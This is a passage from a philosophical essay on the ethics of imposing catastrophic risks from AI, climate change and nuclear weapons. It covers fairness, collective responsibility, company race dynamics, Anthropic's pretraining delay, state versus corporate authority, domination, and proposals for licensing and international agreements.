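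Adding up years of life also ignores who receives them. A policy certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would pass the same test, since 3 percent of 1,400 is 42. The calculation alone does not distinguish this policy from Bostrom's gamble, which is much fairer because everyone lives or dies together.

The owners of AI companies and a farmer in Paraguay who owns no shares would all die if AI fails. If it succeeds, they could all benefit from new medicine, but only the owners would get the profits. Bostrom acknowledges that the people who launch a successful system might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but leaves this outside the scope of his paper. Suppose the farmer has 40 years left and AI has a 10 percent chance of killing her. To keep her life expectancy the same, success must add about 4.4 years to her life. If she has only an even chance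 of getting the new treatments, they must add about nine years.

That is quite possible, and AI would then pass Hansson's fourth rule. It could still fail the fifth if she gained a decade and the owners gained centuries. New medicines have often reached poor countries late. Effective HIV treatment arrived in rich countries in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 2 percent of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed it were receiving it. Millions more have received it since, but it came too late for many people.

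Nobody can guarantee the benefits either, but Bostrom's argument still permits large risks when the benefits are unlikely. If a successful AI had only a 10 percent chance of curing ageing and otherwise added nothing, the highest acceptable risk on his simplest calculation would fall from 97 to 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance of a cure, it would still be 25 percent. The prospect of living 1,400 years is so valuable in this calculation that even a small chance of it outweighs almost everything else. A stronger objection is that the extra centuries may not be worth that much. Bostrom considers the view that years beyond about seventy add little to a life, which would favour delaying AI for much longer. He rejects it because people might value those years far more if they stayed young and healthy.

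### What waiting would cost

Developers could also build superintelligence more slowly, so a fair test has to consider that option alongside building it now and never building it. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 percent.

This result depends on how many people die during the wait. Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. But the current 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. With that rate in his formula, the risk would have to fall to about 6 percent before launch. The right figure is probably somewhat higher, because people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age. Still, if the risk is now 20 percent, waiting a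 year would save 160 million expected lives and lose at most 62 million.

Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they would face in a ten-year wait today. Bostrom doubts that less advanced AI will reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and time to spread. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers or become permanent. These are good reasons to plan a delay carefully, but they do not show that the fastest option is best for the farmer.

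### If nobody is left to pay

Hansson, like McCarthy, thinks that good reasons override the right not to be put at risk without cancelling it, so someone who justifiably endangers others may still owe them something. For example, a rich household that needs to burn fuel to heat its home may still owe the people of Kiribati help with paying for sea walls.

Compensation often falls short even when the victims survive. In the 1980s the United States gave the Marshall Islands a $150 million fund to settle claims over US nuclear tests there. A tribunal awarded more than $2 billion, but the fund ran out with most of that unpaid. A large nuclear war or a severe pandemic would create far more claims and destroy much of the wealth that could pay them, and compensation would be impossible if AI killed everyone.

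Payment for a risk of extinction would therefore have to come in advance. Suppose everyone received $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of death, less than a tenth of the value that American regulators use. A 1 percent risk would cost $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion worldwide, about two-thirds of what the world produces in a year. No company could pay that, and people who preferred safety to $10,000 could not escape the danger by returning the money. Developers could more easily promise everyone access to new medicines or a share of the profits. That would make the exchange fairer if AI succeeded, but people would get nothing if AI killed them before the benefits arrived.

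## Does it matter whether a risk has many authors or few?

Suppose someone drives a gas-guzzling car just for fun. If she had stayed at home, the heatwaves and floods of the coming century would be just as bad, as far as anyone could measure. The same is true of every other driver, so it is hard to find one who has wronged anybody, even though drivers as a group do great harm.

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) concluded that no defensible moral principle obliges individuals to reduce their emissions. He argued that a Sunday drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change, because the planet will warm without it and would not warm noticeably if it were the only drive anyone took. According to a lecture outline of the paper, he allows that it may be morally better not to drive wastefully. He advised enjoying the drive while working to make such drives illegal.

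Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, uses the term "inefficacy argument" for the reasoning that if one act makes no difference to an outcome, the outcome gives you no reason to avoid the act. A nuclear state or an AI company can use the same argument if others would carry on even if it stopped.

### What one contribution adds

The British philosopher Derek Parfit replied in 1984 that an act which harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. That explains what the bean-stealing bandits did wrong. But Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, points out that the implications for each person are unclear. Even if polluters as a group have a duty to stop, an individual polluter may not inherit that duty, and if they do, it may conflict with their own duties.

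Kagan prefers to deny that single acts make no difference. Suppose a shop orders another *T* chickens each time it has sold *T*. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every *T* triggers a new order. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1 in *T* chance of causing *T* more to suffer, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more suffers.

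Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, answers Kagan with the example of a man who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. He prints 20,000 every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. A customer who knows this can be nearly certain that buying a shirt will not cause him to print another. Kagan's calculation works only if sales might really be close to the threshold.

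This is a good objection for products with a lot of waste in the supply chain, but emissions have no equivalent of unsold stock. Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, at about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes according to the IPCC, so each tonne adds about half a trillionth of a degree. Some damage comes at thresholds, as when a river tops its banks, but there are very many thresholds and nobody knows which are close. *Don't Join the Joyride* also denies that emissions are "overkill" cases, in which more people contribute than the harm requires.

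### Nolt's estimate

In 2011 the American philosopher John Nolt tried to calculate how much harm an average American does by emitting greenhouse gases over a lifetime. Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, sets out his reasoning, which has four steps:

1. Take an average American born in 1960 and estimate her emissions up to 2040.
2. Divide them by all the greenhouse gases that will have contributed to climate change by then. Her share is about one two-billionth.
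3. Suppose that climate change kills two billion people, or makes them suffer severely, over the next thousand years.
4. Multiply her share by the number of victims. The result is one person.

The share of one two-billionth is plausible. Someone who emits 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 80 years adds 1,600 tonnes, and people will probably have emitted about 3.2 trillion tonnes in total by 2040. The estimate of two billion victims is much more speculative.

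Kawall also objects to the last step. If an evil genius forced you either to give one person a lethal dose of poison or to divide the dose among two billion people, you should obviously divide it, since a two-billionth of the dose would hurt hardly anyone. He admits the analogy is imperfect, because we know billions of other people are emitting too. Someone who adds a drop to a glass that others have nearly filled with poison is in a worse position than someone who adds it to clean water.

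Kagan objects more generally to dividing up harm like this, because a person can belong to a group that does harm without their own act having any bad effect. If a hundred people push a car off a cliff when ten would have been enough, each person's share of the harm is 1 percent, but the car would have gone over without any one of them.

One way to avoid this problem is to estimate what an extra tonne would do. In 2021 the economist Daniel Bressler calculated that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide added beyond the 2020 rate of emissions would cause one more death this century. That is the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans, according to Columbia University's State of the Planet, so one American would cause about 0.3 deaths. Bressler assumed a high-emissions path, which probably makes his estimate of deaths too high, but he also left out threats that were harder to quantify and said the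 estimate could be "a vast underestimate".

At Bressler's rate, a 25-mile drive in a car that emits 14 kilograms of carbon dioxide causes about three-millionths of a death. That is three times the risk that McCarthy's Sunday driver imposed on Jones, and about ten times the chance that a drive of that length in the United States ends in a fatal crash. People who think a driver should take care not to hit anyone can't consistently dismiss the drive's effect on the climate as too small to count.

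But this doesn't mean everyone must stop emitting at once. Kawall notes that an American who tried to live with almost no emissions might lose her job and health care, and so might suffer as much harm as she spared others. He thinks she should make significant cuts but put more effort into political action that reduces everyone's emissions.

### Counting the authors

Fossil emissions are the most diffuse of these risks, but some people have much more influence over them than others. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Climate Change* (2019) observed that its writer's choice between an SUV and a Prius would make very little difference to the climate, but that the presidents of Toyota and the United States could do a great deal of damage by supporting weaker emissions standards.

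The Carbon Majors database traces emissions to the companies and states that produced the fossil fuel or cement. InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* attributes more than 70 percent of these carbon dioxide emissions since 1854 to 78 producers. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that the number of companies behind half of annual emissions fell to 32 in 2024, from 36 a year earlier and 38 five years earlier. The ten largest were all fully or majority state-owned and accounted for more than a quarter of emissions, according to Carbon Pulse's *32 companies linked to over half of global fossil fuel and cement* (2026).

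These figures include the emissions of the producers' customers. An oil company and a driver therefore both help cause the same tonne of emissions, and blaming the company does not show that the driver is innocent. In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ took a similar view of states, holding that each can be responsible for its own breach even though all contribute to the harm.

| Practice | Who contributes | Who makes the main decisions |
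| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenhouse emissions | Nearly everyone | Governments, and the 32 companies behind over half of fossil carbon dioxide in 2024 (Inside Climate News) |
| Nuclear deterrence | Taxpayers, voters and weapons workers in nuclear states and their allies | Nine governments, some of which let one person order a launch |
| Research on dangerous pathogens | Scientists, universities and funders | A limited number of laboratories and their funders; the American pause of 2014 initially affected 14 institutions |
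| Frontier AI | Staff, investors, chip makers, governments and over a billion users | A handful of companies |

### Power and blame

When a risk has few authors, each seems more responsible, because each can do more to understand and limit the risk. A driver cannot measure what her journey does to the climate, but an AI company employs researchers to study how its models might cause harm, and its chief executive can stop a project with a single decision.

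A few authors can also coordinate more easily than many. On a Saturday morning in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Agreeing in public is much easier than slowing down, but a billion motorists could not even have discussed it together. A small group can also ask for consent more easily than a large one.

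The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, such as governments and regulators. They judged users and other affected people the most vulnerable.

However, AI companies depend on many people who could withhold their help. Engineers write the code, investors pay for the computers, governments approve the data centres, and users provide revenue. Some of the staff evidently feel responsible. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

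These contributions differ greatly. A senior researcher knows about the danger, and the company may struggle to replace her. Someone who pays for a chatbot is more like Budolfson's T-shirt customer, since a company is unlikely to train a smaller model because one subscriber has left. Investors are in between. A large one can demand a seat on the board, but someone who holds a few shares through a pension fund may not know they own them.

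Adding contributors also does not necessarily make the others less responsible. If two men push a third off a roof, neither is only half to blame, and a crowd cheering them on would not reduce their blame. A chief executive who decides to train a dangerous model is responsible for that decision no matter how many people use the model.

A more serious doubt is whether any one company makes much difference to the risk. Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, which is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Divided among five equally important developers, that comes to 16 million each. But if one of them closed and the other four soon built the same systems, the risk might hardly change. The Sunday driver adds a tiny amount to the total that wouldn't be there if she stayed home, whereas much of an AI developer's enormous contribution might have happened anyway. So when only a few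 developers create a risk, each has a larger share of it but may not be able to remove that share by stopping.

### "If we stop, others will continue"

Nuclear states also argue that disarming unilaterally would achieve little. If Britain disarmed, it would remove only about 2 percent of the world's warheads. But nobody would build new warheads to replace them, so whatever danger they create would disappear. Britain's better argument is self-defence, on the grounds that its weapons protect it from Russia's.

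If an AI company closed, its rivals could take on its customers, researchers and computers, so the effect of closing would depend on how much of its work they replaced. If the company's contribution to the risk was 16 million expected deaths and rivals made up for 90 percent of it, closing would still save 1.6 million lives in expectation. The excuse that stopping would make no difference therefore holds only if rivals would replace almost all of that contribution.

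There are reasons to think it would not be. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates everyone else. If so, a leading company that dropped out would presumably slow the others a little.

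Amodei mostly relies on a different argument, that Anthropic makes AI safer than it would otherwise be. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He wants a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a careful company's safety methods and have to become more careful themselves to win back the talented staff it attracts.

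Roger Dearnaley put illustrative numbers on this argument in a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when one company builds advanced AI and a 60 percent chance when its rival does, the first company makes a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

The comparison assumes that taking part decides who gets there first. Suppose instead that a careful company has only a one in four chance of winning the race. Taking part then lowers the risk from 40 percent to 35 percent:

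0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 40% = 35%

If the extra competition also makes every company hurry, adding five percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total returns to 40 percent and the benefit is gone. Several companies may also each believe they are the careful one. If each of four rivals takes part because it thinks it is safer than the other three, at least three are wrong.

Some philosophers would reject the argument even if the numbers were favourable. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and advance the research faster. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored each person's special responsibility for their own actions. Budolfson similarly allows that joining a group assault violates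 the victim's rights even if the victim would have been hurt just as badly without you.

The weakness of this position is that it lets George avoid doing wrong himself while more people die. The position is stronger when the people in danger have refused consent, because they can object to what each company does to them without first proving that its rivals would have behaved better.

### Six weeks

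On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to areas such as alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

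The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, was less optimistic. It used its model to estimate that the resulting median delay to dangerous capabilities would be only two to three days, though it thought this was a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The figure seems to be small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run while the rest of its research continued, rather than because its rivals would fill the gap, so it may not support the view that one company can't change much. It also measures only time, and the benefit could be larger if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the model harder to steal.

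Even a delay of two or three days may be worthwhile. The earlier discussion of waiting assumed a 20 percent risk and safety research that removes a tenth of it each year. On those assumptions, a delay of two and a half days saves about 1.1 million expected lives. The delay would lead to at most about 425,000 additional deaths, if AI would otherwise have prevented every death in the world from the day it arrived. Both figures depend on guesses, but they show why a small effect on a very large risk matters. The same reasoning applies to a company that brings dangerous capabilities forward by two and a half days.

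Budolfson argues in another paper that nobody is obliged to make a futile sacrifice. Anthropic's delay was a sacrifice, but it was not futile if it gained even a few days.

### Stopping together

Rules that bind several companies could do much more. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate on the AI Futures Project's model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project's most ambitious proposal, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would use measures across companies and countries to delay superintelligence until 2040.

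| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one company's pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

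These estimates come from one group's model or from rough calculations by its members, so they are not independent. They suggest that the kind of restraint matters as much as the number of companies that adopt it. A waiting period has a larger effect than a single delayed training run because it applies to every new model.

If a company's reason for continuing is that others would continue, it has a strong reason to support a rule that stops them all. Amodei's position resembles Sinnott-Armstrong's advice to the Sunday driver, since he goes on building AI while asking for laws that would slow him down. But Amodei admits that Anthropic's progress accelerates its competitors, whereas a Sunday drive does not make anyone else drive faster. The company therefore does some damage while it waits for the law.

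Amodei supports slowing down but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to keep its lead.

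Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, have proposed such an agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research, with inspections because neither side trusts the other. Having few developers would help, since inspectors can monitor a few large data centres much more easily than billions of exhaust pipes. A company that says it would stop if its rivals did can support an agreement that requires all of them to stop. If it lobbies against one, it can no longer claim that its rivals leave it no choice.

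## Does it matter whether a state or a company imposes the risk?

Only governments could enforce an agreement of that kind. In February 2026 Stuart Russell accused them of allowing private entities "to essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called a total dereliction of duty. He also thinks the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to disarm, but that investors would fire any who did so alone (Forster, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*).

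Russell objects partly because private companies are imposing the risk. But the sleeping victim in Smith's example would be no safer if the man with the revolver worked for the government. States have imposed the risk of nuclear war for decades, and someone who tolerates that but objects to AI companies needs to explain why the difference between a state and a company matters.

### What a government can claim

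People let governments do things that would be crimes if a company did them. A tax office may take a fifth of your income, and a health authority may confine you to your home during an epidemic. A company that did the same would be guilty of theft and false imprisonment, even if it spent the money just as well. A defender of deterrence could therefore argue that the same act can be permissible for a state and wrong for a company, and use this to distinguish the American nuclear arsenal from an American company's data centre.

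Citizens disagree about which risks are worth taking, and someone has to decide for all of them. An elected government can claim that voters gave it this job. It also has a duty to defend its citizens, and they can vote it out or take it to court if it does badly. A company has no such relationship with the public, because its directors answer mainly to its owners.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for neglecting that purpose, and the directors owe no duty to the people it is meant to benefit.

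*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that companies cannot solve this problem just by behaving well. Meta set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its decisions about what users may post. The board may make those decisions fairer, but it does not justify Meta making rules for so much of the world's speech. Similarly, an AI company that passed every safety test would have shown that it does dangerous work carefully, but not that anyone had authorized the work. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is rightful, which is closer to acceptance than to acceptability because the belief can be mistaken. But performing well is different from having authority whether legitimacy means acceptance or acceptability.

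American leaders have been reluctant to use their authority. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. David Sacks, a White House adviser, answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by telling the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone else's permission. Later that month President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

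Elected American politicians decided to leave companies alone, which gives the companies a little more authority than they would have if no government had considered the matter. But politicians who say that safety is the companies' responsibility are declining to judge how much risk is acceptable, and only they could make that judgment on the public's behalf.

### At the border

A state's authority to impose risk comes from its citizens, so it extends only to them. American voters can authorize their government to impose risks on Americans, but not on a farmer in Paraguay. The state's duty to defend its citizens does not justify imposing risks on foreigners either. A mother may have to risk her own life to protect her children, but that does not entitle her to endanger the neighbours' children to make hers slightly safer.

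If the US government licensed an AI model, the farmer might be glad, since inspectors could have made the model less dangerous. But the licence would not show that she had agreed to the remaining danger, just as RWE's permits did not oblige Lliuya to tolerate a flood.

Autocratic governments have no mandate even from their own citizens, who are therefore not in a much better position than the farmer. If the Chinese government licensed an AI company, that would show the Communist Party's approval but not that Chinese citizens had consented to the risk.

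Companies are often easier to hold to account than states. A government can license a company, fine it or close it, and victims can sue it. States have much stronger protection. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by hearing claims from victims of Nazi massacres and forced labour. Lliuya lost his case against RWE, but a German court heard his evidence, whereas the Marshall Islands could not begin a case against six of the nine nuclear states.

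Governments can have immunity at home too. Nearly 1,200 people sued the United States over cancers and other harm that they blamed on fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. In 1984 a federal judge found that officials had negligently failed to warn people, and ruled for ten of the first 24 claimants. An appeal court overturned the ruling in 1987 because federal law bars lawsuits over officials' policy choices. A company testing bombs for its own purposes could not have used that defence. Congress created a compensation fund in 1990, but the victims could not have forced it to do so.

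But lawsuits would be useless after an extinction, so the power to refuse a licence in advance matters more. The US government has that power over American companies if it chooses to use it.

### Are states exempt from ordinary morality?

Political realists would object that the morality that binds individuals does not bind states, or not in the same way. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that nothing can be unjust where there is no common power to enforce the law, and no such power stands above rulers. George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, argued in 1985 that a government is an agent, so it must serve the interests of the nation it represents and not the moral impulses of individuals.

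Neither argument separates states from companies very well. AI companies also compete with little common power over them, at least while governments decline to regulate. A chief executive, like a president, is an agent with a duty to look after other people's interests. If being an agent exempts a president from ordinary morality, it is hard to see why it would not exempt the head of OpenAI.

McMahan criticizes realism more directly, arguing that people cannot escape the moral constraints that bind them as individuals merely by acting together for political ends. For example, if nobody in a valley may poison the river that the next valley drinks from, the residents do not gain permission by electing a council to do it. The same reasoning applies to Kennan's view of government as an agent, because citizens cannot give their government a right they never had.

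Realists are correct that leaders face dangers that most people do not, since a state under attack cannot call the police. This may be a strong reason to keep nuclear weapons, but anyone can weigh it against the danger to neutral countries, as Kavka did. A realist who accepts that comparison is no longer claiming an exemption. Kennan himself did not think the national interest justified the arms race, and in 1981 he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union immediately cut their arsenals in half.

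### Living at someone's mercy

In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family if they wanted to be "part of their beta test". In March 2020 janitors in San Francisco discovered that they had been cleaning offices used by people with COVID-19 without being told. The boy escaped injury, and a janitor might never have caught the virus, but both still had reason to complain that they had been put at risk without their consent.

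Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, think the complaint about imposed risk is about domination, an idea they take from the republican tradition in philosophy, mainly from Philip Pettit. For Pettit, someone dominates you if they can use power against you without needing a legitimate reason and without facing a significant penalty. An enslaved man whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes all his life is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time.

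Someone who exposes you to a risk may wrong you by dominating you, even if the danger is small and never harms you, because your safety depends on their will. To identify domination, Maheshwari and Nyholm look for a difference in power, dependence that is hard to escape, and a lack of control by the people exposed. Hansson's rule requires a system of risk-taking to benefit each person, and they would also require that it not dominate anyone. Paying the victims does not remove domination, because whoever pays them can still impose the risk again.

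The farmer in Paraguay fits this description closely. She cannot move out of reach of a nuclear war, cannot threaten the United States in return and has no part in its decisions. An American president can order a launch alone and would face retaliation from Russia, but Paraguay could impose no penalty.

It is less clear whether the United States and Russia dominate each other. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that two drunk drivers dominate each other when each endangers the other. But philosophers disagree about whether equals can dominate each other, a question MacRae discusses in *Does domination require unequal power?* If equals cannot, people in neutral countries have a complaint against deterrence that the two rivals do not have against each other.

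An AI company has less freedom than a president in some ways, because courts, investors and governments can interfere. But in January 2026 Amodei himself named AI companies as a source of risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that they control large data centres, know best how to use the most capable models, and in some cases could influence hundreds of millions of users. In November Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is better than no promise, but the company would decide whether the condition had been met, so on Pettit's account the public would be relying on a kind master.

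The domination account seems to condemn anyone who throws a frisbee in a park without asking the people nearby, which is the problem of paralysis again. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer it much as McCarthy does, by letting benefits outweigh the complaint. They also concede that the account fits adults better than children. It is even harder to apply to people not yet born.

A bigger problem is that domination depends little on the size of a risk. A parliament that consulted everyone could approve a 10 percent chance of extinction, while a lone scientist with no supervision might impose a one-in-a-trillion chance. Only the scientist would clearly be dominating people, but the parliament's decision would be far worse. Domination is therefore best treated as an additional complaint, as Maheshwari and Nyholm present it.

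Nationalizing AI companies might reduce domination in a democracy, because citizens would gain some control over them. It would do little for a farmer in another country, who would be subject to a foreign government instead of a foreign company.

### Private reactors, public permission

Since 1954 American law has allowed companies to own civilian nuclear reactors if they hold a federal licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to shut down. People whose interests a licence may affect cannot veto it, but they can ask for a hearing before a body that has the power to refuse it.

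In the 1950s companies hesitated to build reactors because a bad accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the full cost. Manufacturers told Congress they needed protection. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. If the damage exceeded that total, Congress would decide what further help to give victims.

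The limit could matter because in 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation for the Fukushima accident at 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, or more than four times the American fund.

People living near two planned plants in the Carolinas challenged the cap in the 1970s. A federal judge ruled it unconstitutional, partly because it made neighbours bear a cost for the benefit of society as a whole. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 1978, holding that the cap was a reasonable way for Congress to encourage nuclear power. But the neighbours could sue only because the courts accepted that the plants would probably not be built without the cap. On that finding, the law helped to create the danger as well as deciding who would pay for it.

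Elected representatives at least debated the risk and set conditions in the Price-Anderson Act, which they have renewed several times, most recently until 2065. No AI company can point to anything similar. But those conditions moved part of the risk from shareholders to people living near the plants, at the industry's request.

Under this arrangement, every operator helps to pay for an accident at any plant, so each has a reason to care how its competitors behave. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A shared fund for AI accidents might have a similar effect, but no fund could pay for extinction. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller AI accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk before a catastrophe makes compensation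 impossible.

### What authorization would require

To authorize AI development, a government would have to do more than stay silent or welcome a company's promises. Abiri proposes that the rules come from institutions people already recognize, that the public be able to understand the reasons for them, and that people be able to challenge decisions. To prevent domination, someone outside the company must also have the power to refuse before the danger begins. If the danger is worldwide, people in other countries need some representation.

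| Arrangement | Who could refuse a training run | Who could hold them to account | Who has no say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National licensing | A regulator in the developer's country | That country's voters and courts | Everyone abroad |
| Allied public-private project | The governments that run it | Voters in the member countries | Rivals such as China, and countries outside the alliance |
| International agreement | An international agency, or governments acting together | Member governments | Countries that do not join, and citizens whose governments ignore them |

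National licensing is the closest of these to existing policy. Amodei's outline for American legislation in November 2026 had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). That power matters most for authorization because the other measures could leave the final decision with the company.

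*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a licence could develop. Companies would begin by notifying the government before a large training run. Later they would submit a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear plants do, and eventually they might have to wait for approval. Regulators would select runs by the amount of computing power they use, because nobody can be sure of a model's abilities before it is trained. A company that refused to cooperate could not buy enough advanced chips. The scheme would work only while the most capable models need enormous amounts of computing power.

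Amodei compares the evaluators inside Anthropic to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right that the power to penalize is essential. An evaluator who can only publish an alarming report can inform the public but cannot refuse a risk on their behalf.

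Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, for example by writing rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow. Some people on the left have a similar concern. Noah (2026, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*) thinks AI needs regulation but does not want to leave Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

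Sacks's fear that companies would gain power over a regulator is reasonable, and the Price-Anderson Act shows how an industry can shape the terms on which it endangers people. If Anthropic wrote the conditions of its own licence, the licence would be weak evidence of what the public was willing to permit. But this is a reason to have someone else write the rules rather than to go without them, since without rules the companies would keep all of that power. Belfield's threshold would also spare small competitors, since only about five to ten companies could afford a training run large enough to need approval.

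Politics may be a bigger obstacle. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, but any law must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

Belfield also considers a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together. He thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by a single state or by technology companies. It would represent more people, but the governments in charge would have to supervise a project they wanted to succeed. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up for that reason in 1974. China might also see an allied project as a threat and speed up its own work. Belfield hopes for agreements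 with adversaries, but puts them in the project's last phase.

An international agreement would come closest to representing everyone exposed to the risk. Belfield imagines an agency that inspects national regulators, supported by a treaty that would allow only compliant countries to import the best chips. Enforcement might be easier than for nuclear materials, because many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies.

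Britain has proposed something less demanding. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September 2026 that governments must take the biggest decisions about AI, as Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported. In November he called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree while it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four aims:

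- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These measures would give the public much better information, but none specifies how much risk a developer may impose or who can refuse it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This order makes some sense, since most leading developers are based elsewhere, but the agreement would have little force unless governments passed laws to carry it out.

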